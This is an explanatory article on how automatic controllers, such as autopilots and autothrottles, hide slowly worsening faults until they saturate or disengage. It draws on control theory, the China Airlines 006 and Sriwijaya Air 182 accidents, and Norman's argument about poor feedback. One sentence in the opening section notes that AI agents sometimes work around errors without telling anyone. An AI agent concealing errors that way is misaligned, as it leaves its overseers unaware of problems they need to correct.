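# Automation that compensates for slowly developing faults and hides them until it reaches its limits

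## How automatic correction can hide a worsening fault

Compensating automation is any automatic system that keeps a quantity at its target by countering whatever disturbs it. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's wings level, and a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. Such systems deal well with passing disturbances like gusts or an open window. But when a fault slowly gets worse, the correction grows with it, so the readings that people watch stay normal, sometimes for a long time. When the automation reaches the largest correction it can make, or switches itself off, the fault takes effect within a minute or even a few seconds.

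Most of what engineers and psychologists know about this pattern comes from aviation and industrial plants. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines 747 that had an engine fail near California in February 1985. The autopilot rolled the plane against the pull of the failed engine until it could correct no further, and the pilot regained control only at 9,500 feet. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued that poor feedback to the people in charge causes such problems, not too much automation. The same issue has now come up with AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as files and other programs. These agents sometimes work around an error without telling anyone.

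### The control loop and its limit

Cruise control, for example, holds a car at the speed the driver sets. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller moves the throttle to reduce any difference, then repeats the process with the new speed. When the car slows going uphill, the controller opens the throttle further and the speed recovers. Speed is the controlled variable, the quantity that the automation holds at its target. The throttle opening is the correction effort, or how much the automation is doing to hold it there.

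Suppose a car is on cruise control and a brake starts to drag, slightly harder with every kilometre. The controller keeps opening the throttle slightly further to compensate, so the speedometer reading stays the same. A driver working the pedal would feel their foot going down, but a driver on cruise control mostly has the speedometer to go by. In this effect, called masking, the automation's correction hides the fault by keeping the controlled variable at its usual value.

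How completely a fault is masked depends on the controller. The simplest kind, a proportional controller, applies a correction proportional to the present error and always leaves some error. In an example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2020), such a controller misses a new target by 50, 33 or 17 per cent, depending on how strongly it reacts, which an attentive operator could notice. Most practical controllers add an integral term, which sums the error over time and keeps changing the correction as long as any error remains. If the system settles at all, it settles with an error of exactly zero, because any other value would keep the sum changing. After a constant disturbance sets in, the system's output returns to its target and the controller's output settles at whatever value cancels the disturbance.

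This design is common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers belonged to the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) family. So a controller that masks a steady fault almost perfectly is usually an ordinary one working as designed.

But no correction can grow for ever. 20-sim's *Anti-Windup*, a manual page for simulation software, gives the example of a control valve, which cannot be more than fully open. Control authority is the largest correction the automation is able or allowed to make. For example, a designer may allow an autopilot less travel than the pilot has by hand. The remaining margin is the share of that authority not yet in use. When the margin reaches zero, the system is saturated and the loop is in effect open. The sensor still measures and the controller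 still calculates, but a larger command no longer changes anything.

Some systems go further and disengage, switching themselves off and handing control to a person. Autopilots commonly do this when they can no longer cope. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019) object in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that this may bring the pilot back in "at the worst possible time".

### A worked example

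Let x be the distance of the controlled variable from its target, u the correction and d the disturbance, with time t in seconds:

dx/dt = u + d, where d = 0.01t

u = −x − 0.5 ∫x dt, with u never larger than 5 in either direction

x can represent degrees of unwanted bank in an aircraft, though the numbers are only illustrative. The disturbance starts at zero and grows by 0.01 every second.

After about ten seconds, x settles at a constant value. To hold x there, u has to cancel d, so u = −0.01t. With x constant, only the integral term of the correction can still grow. It grows at 0.5x per second and has to grow at 0.01 per second to keep up with d, so 0.5x = 0.01 and x = 0.02.

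| Time (s) | Disturbance d | Correction u | Remaining margin | Deviation x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 250 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 450 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 500 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 560 (u stays at its limit) | 5.6 | −5.0 | 0 | 18 |

The last column stays constant for more than eight minutes. Its value depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. If the fault stopped growing at 499 seconds, x would fall from 0.02 to zero, and the reading would look slightly better even though the controller was using 99.8 per cent of its authority.

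At 500 seconds u reaches its limit. From then on only the excess of d over 5 acts on the system, so s seconds later x = 0.02 + 0.005s², which is 0.5 after ten seconds, 4.5 after thirty and 18 after a minute. A system with no controller would have followed almost the same curve from the start, also reaching 18 after a minute. But at that point its disturbance would be only 0.6, which a person could cancel with a small manual correction, whereas the disturbance at 560 seconds is 5.6, more than the automation can cancel at full output.

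Disengagement makes x grow much faster than saturation does. If the controller switches off at its limit, its correction drops to zero, the whole disturbance of 5 acts at once, and x = 0.02 + 5s + 0.005s². After one second x is already about 5, and it passes 18 after 3.6 seconds, compared with a minute under saturation with the same fault and limit. This is because disengagement removes all the correction built up over 500 seconds, while saturation only stops it from growing. Real aircraft can deviate more slowly than this model, for instance if a trim setting stays in place or the pilot already has a firm hold of the controls.

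Saturation also causes wind-up, in which the integral term keeps summing the error after the correction reaches its limit. By 560 seconds the formula gives a correction of about 204, but the controller can apply only 5. If the fault disappeared at that moment, the controwould stay at full correction long after it was needed and push x far past the target.

The fault was visible in u the whole time. An alert on u set at half authority would sound at 250 seconds, 250 seconds before saturation. An alarm set to sound when x reaches 1, fifty times its normal reading, would sound 14 seconds after saturation, or a fifth of a second after disengagement. No threshold on x gives useful notice in this example, because x does not move until the margin is gone.

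Eraslan and colleagues turn the same idea into a formula for aircraft. For each actuator (a device that moves a control surface), they compute 1 − |u|/u_max, where u_max is the actuator's limit. This is the remaining margin in the table. In flight simulations with an airline pilot and several university students, people who watched this margin and stepped in when it shrank kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and preserved more of the margin. But the participants had trained for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a crew would perform if the fault surprised them.

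### Looking at the effort in real machines

Feedback weakens the visible effect of a fault, which makes faults harder to detect while a controller is running, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) points out. The paper also describes tests on a helicopter model in which detection software overcame this difficulty. The software had access to both the measured behaviour and the controller's commands, and it found all three separate ten-second faults.

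Drones provide a better test because the damage was physical and increased in steps. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) used 247 flights with a four-rotor drone to compare intact propellers with propellers that had 10 or 15 per cent damage to the blade tips. With 10 per cent damage, the drone flew almost exactly as it did undamaged, so its flight path gave little reason to ground it. At 15 per cent it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently.

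The rotor speeds did reflect the damage. They follow the controller's output, so they record how much it is correcting. The team measured how closely each reading resembled the one before it, because a system nearing instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which makes successive readings more alike. This similarity increased with damage. A randomly chosen similarity value from the flights with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from the intact flights 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 15 per cent damage, the figure was 76 per cent. The signal at 10 per cent damage is therefore real across hundreds of flights but weak in any single measurement. The method also needs a baseline from intact flights, and it doesn't show how close the system is to failure.

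The drones also failed somewhat differently from the system in the worked example. Vibration from the damaged blade contaminated the sensor signal until the control loop began to oscillate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a controller can mask damage and that its output is the place to look for it, but it did not measure a system running out of control authority.

### Failures that resemble masking

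Collections of automation accidents tend to group masking with other failures that take people by surprise. Each kind leaves different traces, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sheridan and Nadler summarise the case of an Airbus A300 that stalled off the coast of Florida. The crew believed that the autothrottles, which adjust engine power to hold a set speed, were still working, but they had disengaged. The only signs were an indicator that changed from green to amber and a button light that went out. The aircraft gradually slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had set. This was a silent failure, meaning one that produces no signal its overseers notice, but it was the reverse of masking because the autothrottles were making no correction and airspeed was drifting the whole time. A gauge of the automation's effort would have shown no activity, but an ordinary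 low-speed alert would have caught the problem early.

Inattention also differs from masking, because the signs of trouble are visible but nobody notices them. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. The instruments were working and a chime sounded as the aircraft left its altitude, but nobody reacted, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. The altimeters showed the descent, whereas in a masking case they would have shown a normal altitude while the automation compensated for the fault.

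A sudden breakdown gives no early evidence anywhere. If the disturbance in the worked example jumped instantly from 0 to 6, the controller would hit its limit in little more than a second, and no alert on u or x would give useful warning. Only a fault that grows slowly enough can give the long notice seen in the example. Masking is frustrating because the people in charge have time to act but do not know it. Accidents can mix these types. For example, a tired crew may overlook the few signs of effort that a masking autopilot leaves.

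### Early warnings from human-factors research

Well before computers ran most cockpits, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were worrying about automation that fails unnoticed. In the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) complained that autopilots had "a disconcerting way of failing 'gracefully'", so that a crew might not notice until the aircraft was far out of limits. Their examples were the L-1011 in the Everglades and a Pan American 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after its autopilot disengaged. Both were silent disengagements rather than early cases of masking, despite the word "gracefully".

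The part of Wiener and Curry's report that does apply here is about the person's role. When a machine does the controlling, the person monitors it, and they treated it as an open question whether someone monitoring detects failures better or worse than someone actively flying. They suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious, because people learn to trust it and are no longer expecting trouble when it fails.

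They were also wary of the obvious solution of adding another alarm. A Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts and a 747 had 455, and crews learn to ignore an alarm that has often been false. The alert at half authority could have the same problem. The worked example leaves out gusts, but in rough air an autopilot might repeatedly pass half its authority for a second or two, and crews would soon ignore an alert that sounded each time. A usable version would have to respond to effort that stays high or keeps climbing, and would have to stand out among the hundreds of other alerts.

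Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the mechanism more directly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. She observed that automatic control can "'camouflage' system failure by controlling against the variable changes", so that trends become apparent only when they are beyond control. She recommended that the automation also watch for unusual movement of variables. In the worked example, those variables would have to include the correction, because the controlled variable, x, hardly moves.

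Bainbridge also gives broader reasons why the handover goes so badly. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill also fades with disuse. Operators also need time to build up a picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. That is far longer than the 60 seconds of the saturation case or the 3.6 seconds after a disengagement.

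Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An autopilot that sounds a loud horn when it disconnects at its limit meets this requirement, but the pilot still has to take over when the aircraft is hardest to fly. An obvious warning at disconnection would address the problem in the A300 and L-1011 cases. When automation masks a fault, the pilot needs an earlier warning that the system is under strain, while it can still compensate.

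### Decompensation

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, and his colleagues call the general pattern decompensation. Physicians use the word when a weakened heart has kept up for a while by working harder but no longer can. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat define decompensation as the exhaustion of a system's capacity to adapt while disturbances or challenges cascade. In the first phase, automatic loops compensate for a growing disturbance and performance looks normal. In the second, the loops can no longer compensate and performance collapses.

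Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, emphasizes how much capacity a system has left. A system is saturated when current demands have used up its "capacity for maneuver", the idea behind the margin formula for aircraft. Risk of saturation compares the remaining capacity with what ongoing and coming events will require, which is more useful than the margin alone. In the worked example, half the authority lasts 250 seconds because the fault grows by 0.01 a second. If the fault grew ten times as fast, the same half would last 25 seconds, so a pilot who saw "50 per cent" on a display would also need to know which rate applied.

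Woods applies the idea to organisations as well as machines. Staff in a hospital emergency department, for example, adapt how they work as patient loads change. People in many roles anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps, and because they do it well, others in the organisation easily miss how much depends on that spare capacity and cut it to meet production pressure. The idea that people can mask problems in the same way as an automatic controller seems plausible, but it is much harder to test. An engineer can look up the autopilot's limit, whereas there is no agreed unit for a hospital's capacity for maneuver, and Woods accepts that the boundary is uncertain and keeps moving. The evidence for the wider theory is largely case studies.

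Aviation has well-documented cases of automation masking faults. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) reports on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes obscured the misbehaviour of other automated systems. By compensating for it, they could also put an aircraft into unusual states from which crews found it even harder to recover, and difficulty in changing the automation's settings could lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". Because the sample contains only incidents and accidents, it can show that compensation does harm in this way, but not how often an autopilot compensates for a fault without incident until a mechanic finds it on the ground. Without that number, nobody can say how dangerous masking is per flight.

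## Two airliners with uneven engine thrust: China Airlines 006 and Sriwijaya Air 182

In two accidents almost 36 years apart, flight recorders stored both a growing fault and the autopilot's response to it. In each, the engines on one side produced more thrust than those on the other. Uneven thrust swings the nose towards the weaker side, and the aircraft then rolls that way. Pilots normally stop the swing with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin. Both autopilots instead countered the roll with ailerons and spoilers. Ailerons are hinged surfaces on the wings, and spoilers are panels that rise from the top of a wing to reduce its lift. The pilots' control wheel turned along with them, so its angle roughly showed how much the autopilot was correcting.

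### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet with 274 people aboard, almost ten hours out of Taipei and about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident that followed, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the recorder data almost second by second.

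Light turbulence had made the airspeed fluctuate. The system controlling thrust pulled all four throttles back and then, at 10:11:10, began pushing them forward again. Three engines returned to cruise thrust, but the No. 4 engine, the outermost on the right wing, "hung", running at low thrust without speeding up. This happened because wear of about four thousandths of an inch inside its fuel control left it slightly short of fuel for accelerating, and it was probably also supplying most of the air for the air conditioning.

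The autopilot began turning the control wheel left to keep the wings level. At 10:12:30 the wheel was about 7 degrees left of centre. Twelve seconds later the engine flamed out (combustion stopped), and within about half a minute the wheel had moved to roughly 20 degrees. At 10:13:43 it reached 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit. The aircraft was still at 40,900 feet, banked about 3 degrees left. A pilot could turn the wheel much further by hand, and the recorder registered 59 degrees during the dive that followed.

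After the flameout the engine had almost no thrust left to lose, but the correction kept growing because the aircraft was slowing down. The other three engines could not maintain its speed at that altitude, and ailerons have less effect in slower air. The Board added that countering the uneven thrust with roll alone made the aircraft slip sideways, which increased drag and slowed it further. The correction therefore helped the disturbance grow, whereas in the worked example the disturbance grew by itself.

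The captain was concentrating on the airspeed. The flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, although the crew could not expect a restart to work above 30,000 feet, and the first officer was asking air traffic control for a lower altitude. At about 10:14:30 the captain took the autopilot out of its altitude-holding mode and used it to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster by hand.

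By then the autopilot had been at its limit for 67 seconds. The aircraft had rolled back through level in the first 15 seconds, reached 23 degrees of right bank 35 seconds later, and was at 64 degrees when the captain disconnected the autopilot. The bank followed the saturation curve from the worked example, but more steeply because the airspeed was falling. Disconnecting the autopilot removed the remaining correction, and the wheel returned to centre over three or four seconds.

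The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, with its nose as far as 68 degrees below the horizon, and rolled completely over. It was now in cloud, and when the pilots saw the horizon lines spin on their attitude displays, which show bank and pitch, they thought the displays had failed. Forces of about five times gravity broke sections off the tail. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

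### What the Board blamed

The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control of the airplane". For almost three minutes after the engine hung, the attitude display showed level wings or a very slight bank, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the Board accepted that the wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan.

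But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and made no recommendations. Donald Norman later used the accident to argue that the problem was poor feedback from the automation.

The Board had good reasons for blaming the captain. Under the procedure in Boeing's training manual, a pilot who loses an engine on autopilot adds thrust and trims the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disengages the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. The pilot has to look at the wheel to judge how much rudder is needed. The captain used no rudder before losing control. He had practised engine failures in the simulator but had never had one in flight.

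The captain can also be faulted for the last minute. Masking ended at 10:13:58, when the aircraft rolled through level. For the next 52 seconds, a growing bank to the right was visible on the attitude display, which is directly beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. His inattention in this part of the accident was similar to that of the crew over the Everglades.

At 10:13:40, three seconds before the autopilot ran out of authority, a captain with a perfect instrument scan would have seen a 3-degree left bank on the attitude display. The Board argued that a crew had "more than enough time" to react, and pointed out that the same aircraft had lost thrust on the same engine on two flights in the previous week and continued safely both times. However, the logbook entries describe only the engine, not whether the autopilot was flying or how far the wheel had moved, so they are weak evidence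 about how easy the problem was to notice.

The Board also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but rejected it because the captain was alert to the engine problem. The first officer, who had had less time off duty, noticed the falling speed and the bank, though he didn't notice the bank until about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

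The second accident involved two automatic systems, each of which hid part of the problem. On 9 January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 took off from Jakarta for Pontianak with 62 people aboard. The preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2021) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, gives the captain's experience as almost 18,000 flying hours, half of them on the 737. The final report followed in November 2022, and AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height* reproduces much of its analysis.

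About two minutes after take-off, the crew's settings required less thrust, and the autothrottle commanded both thrust levers back. Friction or binding in its connecting mechanism held the right lever in place, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever back further than usual to reduce total thrust. As a result, the airspeed settled at about 238 knots and stayed there until the autopilot disengaged.

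But the engines' thrust was now increasingly uneven, which pulled the aircraft to the left. The autopilot was turning the aircraft right to avoid some cloud, and it applied right roll to counter the pull. It was therefore correcting for a disturbance that the autothrottle had created by compensating for the stuck lever. The figures below combine the extracts in AeroInside with SKYbrary's summary, *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*. Engine speed is a percentage of a reference fan speed.

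| Local time | Left engine | Right engine | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:38:40 | 92% | 92% | about 20° right |
| 14:39:19 | 82% | 92% | about 15° right |
| 14:39:40 | about 68% | 92% | 15° right |
| 14:39:48 | 59% | 92% | level |
| 14:40:03 | 35% | 92% | 37° left |

At 14:39:40 the control wheel was 19 degrees to the right and the ailerons were at about the limit of what the autopilot could command. The right bank disappeared in the next eight seconds and the aircraft began rolling left. The pilots were dealing with routine tasks at the time. The first officer called out that they were approaching 11,000 feet, called for an altimeter change, and then acknowledged a clearance to climb higher.

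At 14:40:03, with the aircraft banked 37 degrees to the left, a "BANK ANGLE" warning sounded. Two seconds later the captain disconnected the autopilot, removing its right-roll input. He then turned the wheel left, into the roll, by 10 to 18 degrees for four seconds, and the bank increased to about 49 degrees. He reversed to 33 degrees right, but the nose had dropped and the aircraft hit the sea less than half a minute later, killing everyone aboard.

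The investigators' explanation for those four seconds is that the captain had not looked at the attitude display. He had asked for a right turn and may have felt that the wheel was over to the right. The warning did not give the direction of the bank, and when it sounded, he may have concluded that the aircraft was rolling too far right.

If that is correct, the captain noticed the correction but misread it. A wheel held 20 degrees off centre was plainly abnormal on the 747, which was flying straight, but on the 737 a wheel turned right during a right turn looked like part of the turn. The investigators noted that the wheel normally returns to neutral once a turn is under way, so it was abnormal for it to stay turned, but a pilot would have to watch it for several seconds to see that. Showing pilots how much control the autopilot is applying is therefore of limited use without some sign of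 how much the manoeuvre should need.

### The thrust-split monitor

The 737 had a safeguard against this fault, a function of the autothrottle computer called the cruise thrust split monitor. If the engines' thrust is uneven and a spoiler has risen by at least 2.5 degrees, the monitor disengages the autothrottle so that the thrust levers stop moving apart. Spoiler movement is part of the roll correction, so the monitor works much like the alert on u in the worked example.

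The investigators calculated that the spoiler was at 3.7 degrees at 14:39:40 and that the monitor should have acted then. It acted 30 seconds later, after the captain had turned the wheel beyond the autopilot's limit and so raised a spoiler further. According to the extracts in AeroInside, the monitor probably acted late because the computer was receiving a spoiler reading that was too low. The investigators could not determine whether a sensor, an actuator or a linkage was responsible. The flight recorder did not store spoiler positions, so Boeing estimated the 3.7 degrees from the wheel angle, assuming the controls were adjusted normally.

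The monitor's designers planned for a missing signal. If the spoiler reading is invalid, the computer assumes that the spoiler is above 2.5 degrees and lets the monitor act. This does not help when the reading is believable but wrong. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states that only a maintenance test can detect such a failure and requires airlines to repeat the test regularly.

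The monitor could also fail to act when nothing was broken. The FAA's later rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, orders wiring and other changes on the 737-300 and -400 because ordinary tolerances in adjusting the controls could keep the spoilers below the level the monitor needs. The monitor's threshold was too close to the autopilot's limit, with an estimated difference of 1.2 degrees of spoiler on the accident flight. Even if the monitor had acted at 14:39:40, the autopilot would have run out of authority at about the same moment, and the crew would have had 23 seconds before the bank-angle warning. Later rules on autopilot alerts address the problem of warning earlier.

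The stuck lever was an old fault. Pilots had reported 65 autothrottle problems on this aircraft since 2013. In almost half of the repairs, engineers cleaned electrical connectors, ran the computer's self-test, and signed the aircraft off when the test found no fault. The electronics were sound, but there was friction in the mechanical linkage. Nobody examined the linkage along its full length, although eight reports described a right lever that was slow to respond or hard to move.

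A 737 can legally fly without a working autothrottle because the pilots can move the thrust levers by hand, as TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) reports. Sriwijaya Air had listed the autothrottle as a deferred defect on 4 January 2021. Engineers cleaned a switch the next day and closed the entry, but flight data from 7 January showed uneven thrust again. Leaving the autothrottle off would probably have been safer than this repair, because a pilot reducing power by hand would have felt that one lever was stiff.

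### How long the crews had

The recorder data allow a direct comparison of the two flights.

| | China Airlines 006 | Sriwijaya Air 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven thrust begins to autopilot at its limit | 2 min 33 s | about 1 min |
| Autopilot at its limit to wings level | 15 s | about 8 s |
| Wings level to autopilot disconnection | 52 s | 17 s |
| Bank at disconnection | 64° right | more than 37° left |

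On both aircraft, the engine instruments gave the earliest indication of engine trouble. Everyone in the 747's cockpit knew about it from these gauges and was working on it, but the captain had no sense of how much control input the autopilot was using to hold the wings level. The 737 pilots apparently did not know about their engine problem, although the gauges and the thrust levers both showed it. The two engine speeds were already ten percentage points apart 44 seconds before the bank-angle warning.

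The attitude displays gave much shorter notice. On the 747, the display looked normal until the autopilot had been at its limit for several seconds. On the 737, it showed an ordinary right turn until about 14:39:40, then level wings when the aircraft should have been turning, then a bank in the wrong direction. The warning came 15 seconds after the display showed level wings.

### Complacency as an explanation

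In accident reports, complacency means trusting an automatic system so much that one checks it too little. The Indonesian investigators wrote that complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's belief, might have reduced the pilots' active monitoring. Their evidence is that neither pilot reacted to the roll, although 17 seconds passed between the first officer's callouts of "approaching 11,000" and "set standard". However, they could not establish what the pilots were doing in that interval. The explanation is therefore close to circular, because the main evidence of complacency is the same missed roll that complacency is meant to explain.

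Other crews mostly missed the same fault, at least at the thrust levers, which weakens this explanation. Flight data showed that this aircraft's levers had moved apart on seven earlier flights. FlightGlobal reports that none of the pilots logged it and most did not recall it. According to the extracts in AeroInside, the pilots interviewed had not noticed the levers until something else drew their attention, and pilots in simulator trials in Jakarta and Las Vegas did not notice them until they scanned the engine gauges. Pilots had no need to attend to the levers in that phase of the flight, because no change of power was due.

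One of the seven flights, on 15 March 2020, had the same captain as the accident flight. The aircraft rolled 41 degrees to the left before the crew noticed the uneven thrust, matched the levers and flew on. The investigators suggested that the experience had not changed his view that the automation was reliable. The flight also shows that he could fix the problem once he had recognised it.

The FAA had considered the same question two decades earlier. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) ordered airlines to replace the autothrottle computers on these models after reports of thrust levers that "slowly move apart". Boeing had issued a procedure for pilots in 1994. The FAA agreed that the procedure would work if crews followed it, but judged it inadequate on its own because crews may not recognise an abnormality that develops over a long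 period. The agency knew of eight incidents in which pilots had intervened late. The bank exceeded 30 degrees in six of them and 40 degrees in two.

These eight incidents make it hard to treat the Sriwijaya pilots as unusually careless. If many trained crews miss the same slow movement, it is probably easy to miss. The incidents don't show how often crews miss it, though, since nobody counted the crews who matched the levers early.

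In the Jakarta trials, the pilots had enough time to follow the flight path and recognised that the aircraft was deviating from it. Pilots in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong, which makes a deviation easier to notice, but the result still suggests that a pilot looking at the attitude display could have noticed the roll. Poor monitoring is therefore a reasonable explanation for the last 15 seconds before the warning, but a weak one for the minute before that. The same distinction applies to the 747, where the captain's attitude display showed a plainly wrong attitude for 52 seconds. "Complacent" is an odd word for him, though, because he was concentrating hard on the wrong instrument.

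Flying by hand would probably have kept the China Airlines captain aware of the growing roll force, as the NTSB thought. But hand-flying does not always prevent this kind of accident. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes an accident after take-off from Bucharest in which the co-pilot was flying manually while the autothrottle pulled the left thrust lever back over 42 seconds and the right one stayed at take-off power.

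The case for blaming the displays depends on whether better ones were practical. On the 747, a mark showing the autopilot's limit of 22.9 degrees would have let a pilot who looked at the wheel see how much margin remained. On the 737, the autothrottle computer already received the speeds of both engines, so an alert for a growing difference between them would have needed no new sensor and would not have depended on the spoilers. The difficulty is false alarms, because pilots had logged 61 differences between the two engines' readings on this aircraft, mostly during descent. An alert that sounded each time might have become another one that crews ignored, but it might also have led someone to find the stiff lever years earlier.

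## Donald Norman's argument: the problem is poor feedback, not too much automation

In the 1980s, people who studied industrial accidents often blamed "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over so much of the work that operators no longer knew what was happening and were losing their skills. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted much of this description but disagreed about the cause. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk situations, and it came out in 1990.

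### The argument step by step

Norman's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation does its job well in normal conditions, and airline accident rates have fallen as it has spread.
2. It leaves little trace of what it is doing, so the crew loses touch with the state of the aircraft.
3. Sooner or later something happens that the automation cannot handle, and a crew that has lost touch cannot take over in time.
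4. A crew can lose touch in the same way when a person is flying and says nothing.
5. A person who flew and talked would keep the captain informed, even though the captain would be doing no more of the flying than with an autopilot.

Norman concludes that the lack of feedback causes the harm, not the automation itself. A critic of automation could accept everything in his account up to the late takeover, so his argument depends on the comparison with human pilots.

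Norman distinguishes physical distance from what he calls mental isolation. His example is a paper mill where operators once walked the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process, and now sit above it in a soundproof, air-conditioned control room. He thinks the distance would be harmless if the instruments kept the operators as well informed as their senses had.

Norman includes China Airlines 006 as one of his three cases and counts it among those where the crew was unaware of the developing problem. This is only partly right, because the crew knew about the engine problem. The other two cases support his argument better.

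### A fuel leak at 35,000 feet

Norman found his clearest example in a February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of incidents. A three-engined jet had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the aircraft's systems, was feeding all three engines from the number 2 fuel tank, but saw that the level in the number 3 tank was falling. He told the captain, who sent him into the cabin to look at the wing through a window.

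While the second officer was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was "cocked to the right". He told the first officer, who was flying, to turn off the autopilot and check. The aircraft tended to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and described fuel swirling off the outer half of the wing and vapour covering the inner half. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) out of balance.

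The autopilot had been gradually turning the wheel further as the wing got lighter, and neither pilot noticed until the second officer spoke up. Switching off the autopilot was a useful test, but it was safe only because the correction was still small.

Norman stresses that the second officer did not know what was wrong. The officer's puzzled remark was enough to make the captain look around the cockpit and notice the wheel. Norman suggests that the autopilot could also have alerted the crew if it had been able to report that it was correcting more than usual, or more than when they engaged it.

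The case can also be read as support for Norman's opponents, who would expect the person actively running a system to be the one who finds its fault. The second officer was managing the fuel himself. He knew which tank the engines were drawing from, so he knew that the number 3 gauge should stay still. The pilots had left the autopilot to keep the wings level, and they did not notice the wheel's position. The second officer also had an easier signal to read, because no automation was topping up the leaking tank and its gauge fell.

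### A captain who did not answer

Norman's other case involves no automation. In June 1979 an Air New England commuter aircraft crashed while landing at Hyannis, on Cape Cod, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The first officer had told the captain that the approach was too low. The captain did not reply, but he hardly ever replied to such calls, even though the rules required him to. He also often flew low. He was the president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer.

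The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead of a heart attack. The investigators thought that the captain's silence alone would probably not have alerted him, but that the steep approach, the rapid descent and the high airspeed should have. They also cited a simulator study by United Airlines in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

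Norman calls this case important evidence that automation is not the key issue. It shows that a crew can miss a failure without automation, but automation could still be a cause of the accidents where it is present. The case also differs from masking because nothing was correcting the descent and the instruments showed it throughout.

The first officer at Hyannis was also watching someone else fly, with no more direct control of the aircraft than a pilot monitoring an autopilot. The case removes the automation but keeps the passive role, so someone who blames passivity could use it as easily as Norman does. It also fits poorly with the idea that talk keeps a crew safe, since the first officer did speak. He got no reply, and had no reason to treat the silence as alarming.

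### Handing over to an autopilot or to a colleague

Norman then asks readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, both flights are automated. If fuel starts leaking from one wing, the autopilot compensates and the crew notices only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for a cause.

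The captain is equally passive in both versions, so if he does better with the talkative first officer, his own lack of control cannot explain the difference. However, besides talking, the first officer has his hands on the wheel and feels the force building up. The thought experiment shows that a captain can safely be passive when somebody else in the cockpit is not, but it leaves open whether a machine's report would work as well.

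Norman is also only predicting what the first officer would do. He had some support from his colleague Edwin Hutchins, whose work on navigation teams suggested that constant conversation keeps everyone informed and helps catch errors. But a pilot flying by hand may still not notice a slow change soon enough, as the Bucharest accident showed.

### Why automation stays silent

Norman says designers leave out feedback partly through a lack of sensitivity, but also because the automation does not need it. A designer asked to build a device that holds the wings level has finished when it does so. A display for the pilot would not make the device work better. The pilot needs the display only when the device fails or meets something its designer did not expect.

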